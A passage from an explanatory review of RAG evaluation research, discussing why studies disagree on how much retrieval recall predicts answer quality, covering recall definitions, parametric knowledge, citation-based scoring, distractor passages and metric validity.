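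Approximation can make a search miss relevant passages. In *Practical RAG Evaluation*, a common approximate method scored the same as exact search at finding highly graded passages in its top 10. Also compressing the vectors to 8-bit numbers lowered that score by 12%.

### Why the results differ

Each difference between the studies changes a part of the accuracy split.

**S depends on what counts as found.** Brabant (2026), in *Evaluating RAG Metrics in Applied Contexts*, had two people rate a company system's answers to 96 questions in French. When recall was the share of the evidence's words that the search returned, it had a correlation of 0.35 with the ratings. When any passage from the right document counted as found, the correlation was 0.05. Those documents averaged 1,112 words, and the evidence was sometimes a single word. Recall against an exact search doesn't measure S, so it could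 fall to 0.4 while S stayed the same.

What the model already knows raises its accuracy without full evidence. This narrows the gap between its accuracy with and without full evidence, so retrieval matters less. Schwartz and colleagues limited this effect by telling the model to use only the documents, though a model may not fully follow this instruction. Samuel and colleagues limited it by requiring citations in the TREC tests. When they used a score that doesn't require citations, the correlation between α-nDCG and the coverage of GPT-Researcher's one-query reports on NeuCLIR fell from 0.81 to 0.68.

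How much retrieval appears to matter depends partly on how the answer is scored. Suppose a system answers "Denmark" to the question about the architect of the Sydney Opera House, from memory and without a citation. Joren and colleagues would count it as correct. Under the citation rule, its nugget coverage would be 0. On Schwartz and colleagues' scale, it would lose points if the ideal answer also named Jørn Utzon. Retrieval will appear to matter more under the last two rules because they reward information that the reader is more likely to include if the search supplies it.

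Recall and All-Recall can't fall when a search adds irrelevant passages, even if the answers get worse. In tests by Schwartz and colleagues, answers on arXiv were best when k was close to the number of relevant documents. The irrelevant documents there were abstracts from a neighbouring field. On the simpler HotpotQA sentences, answers kept improving as k grew. *Practical RAG Evaluation* doesn't account for distraction in its main score, but suggests reporting the share of retrieved passages graded 1 or 2 for models that are easily misled. Dimitropoulos and Mamoulis always supplied ten passages, so they didn't test longer lists.

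A metric can also correlate with answer quality without helping to choose between systems. Brabant's example is an imaginary metric that measures only how easy a question is. It would correlate with answer quality because easy questions get better answers, but it would give every system the same score. Brabant tested a single system and couldn't rule this problem out. The by-topic correlations on NeuCLIR have the same weakness, because they mix easy and hard topics. Comparing retrievers by their averages over the same topics avoids it, but leaves only 15 data points.
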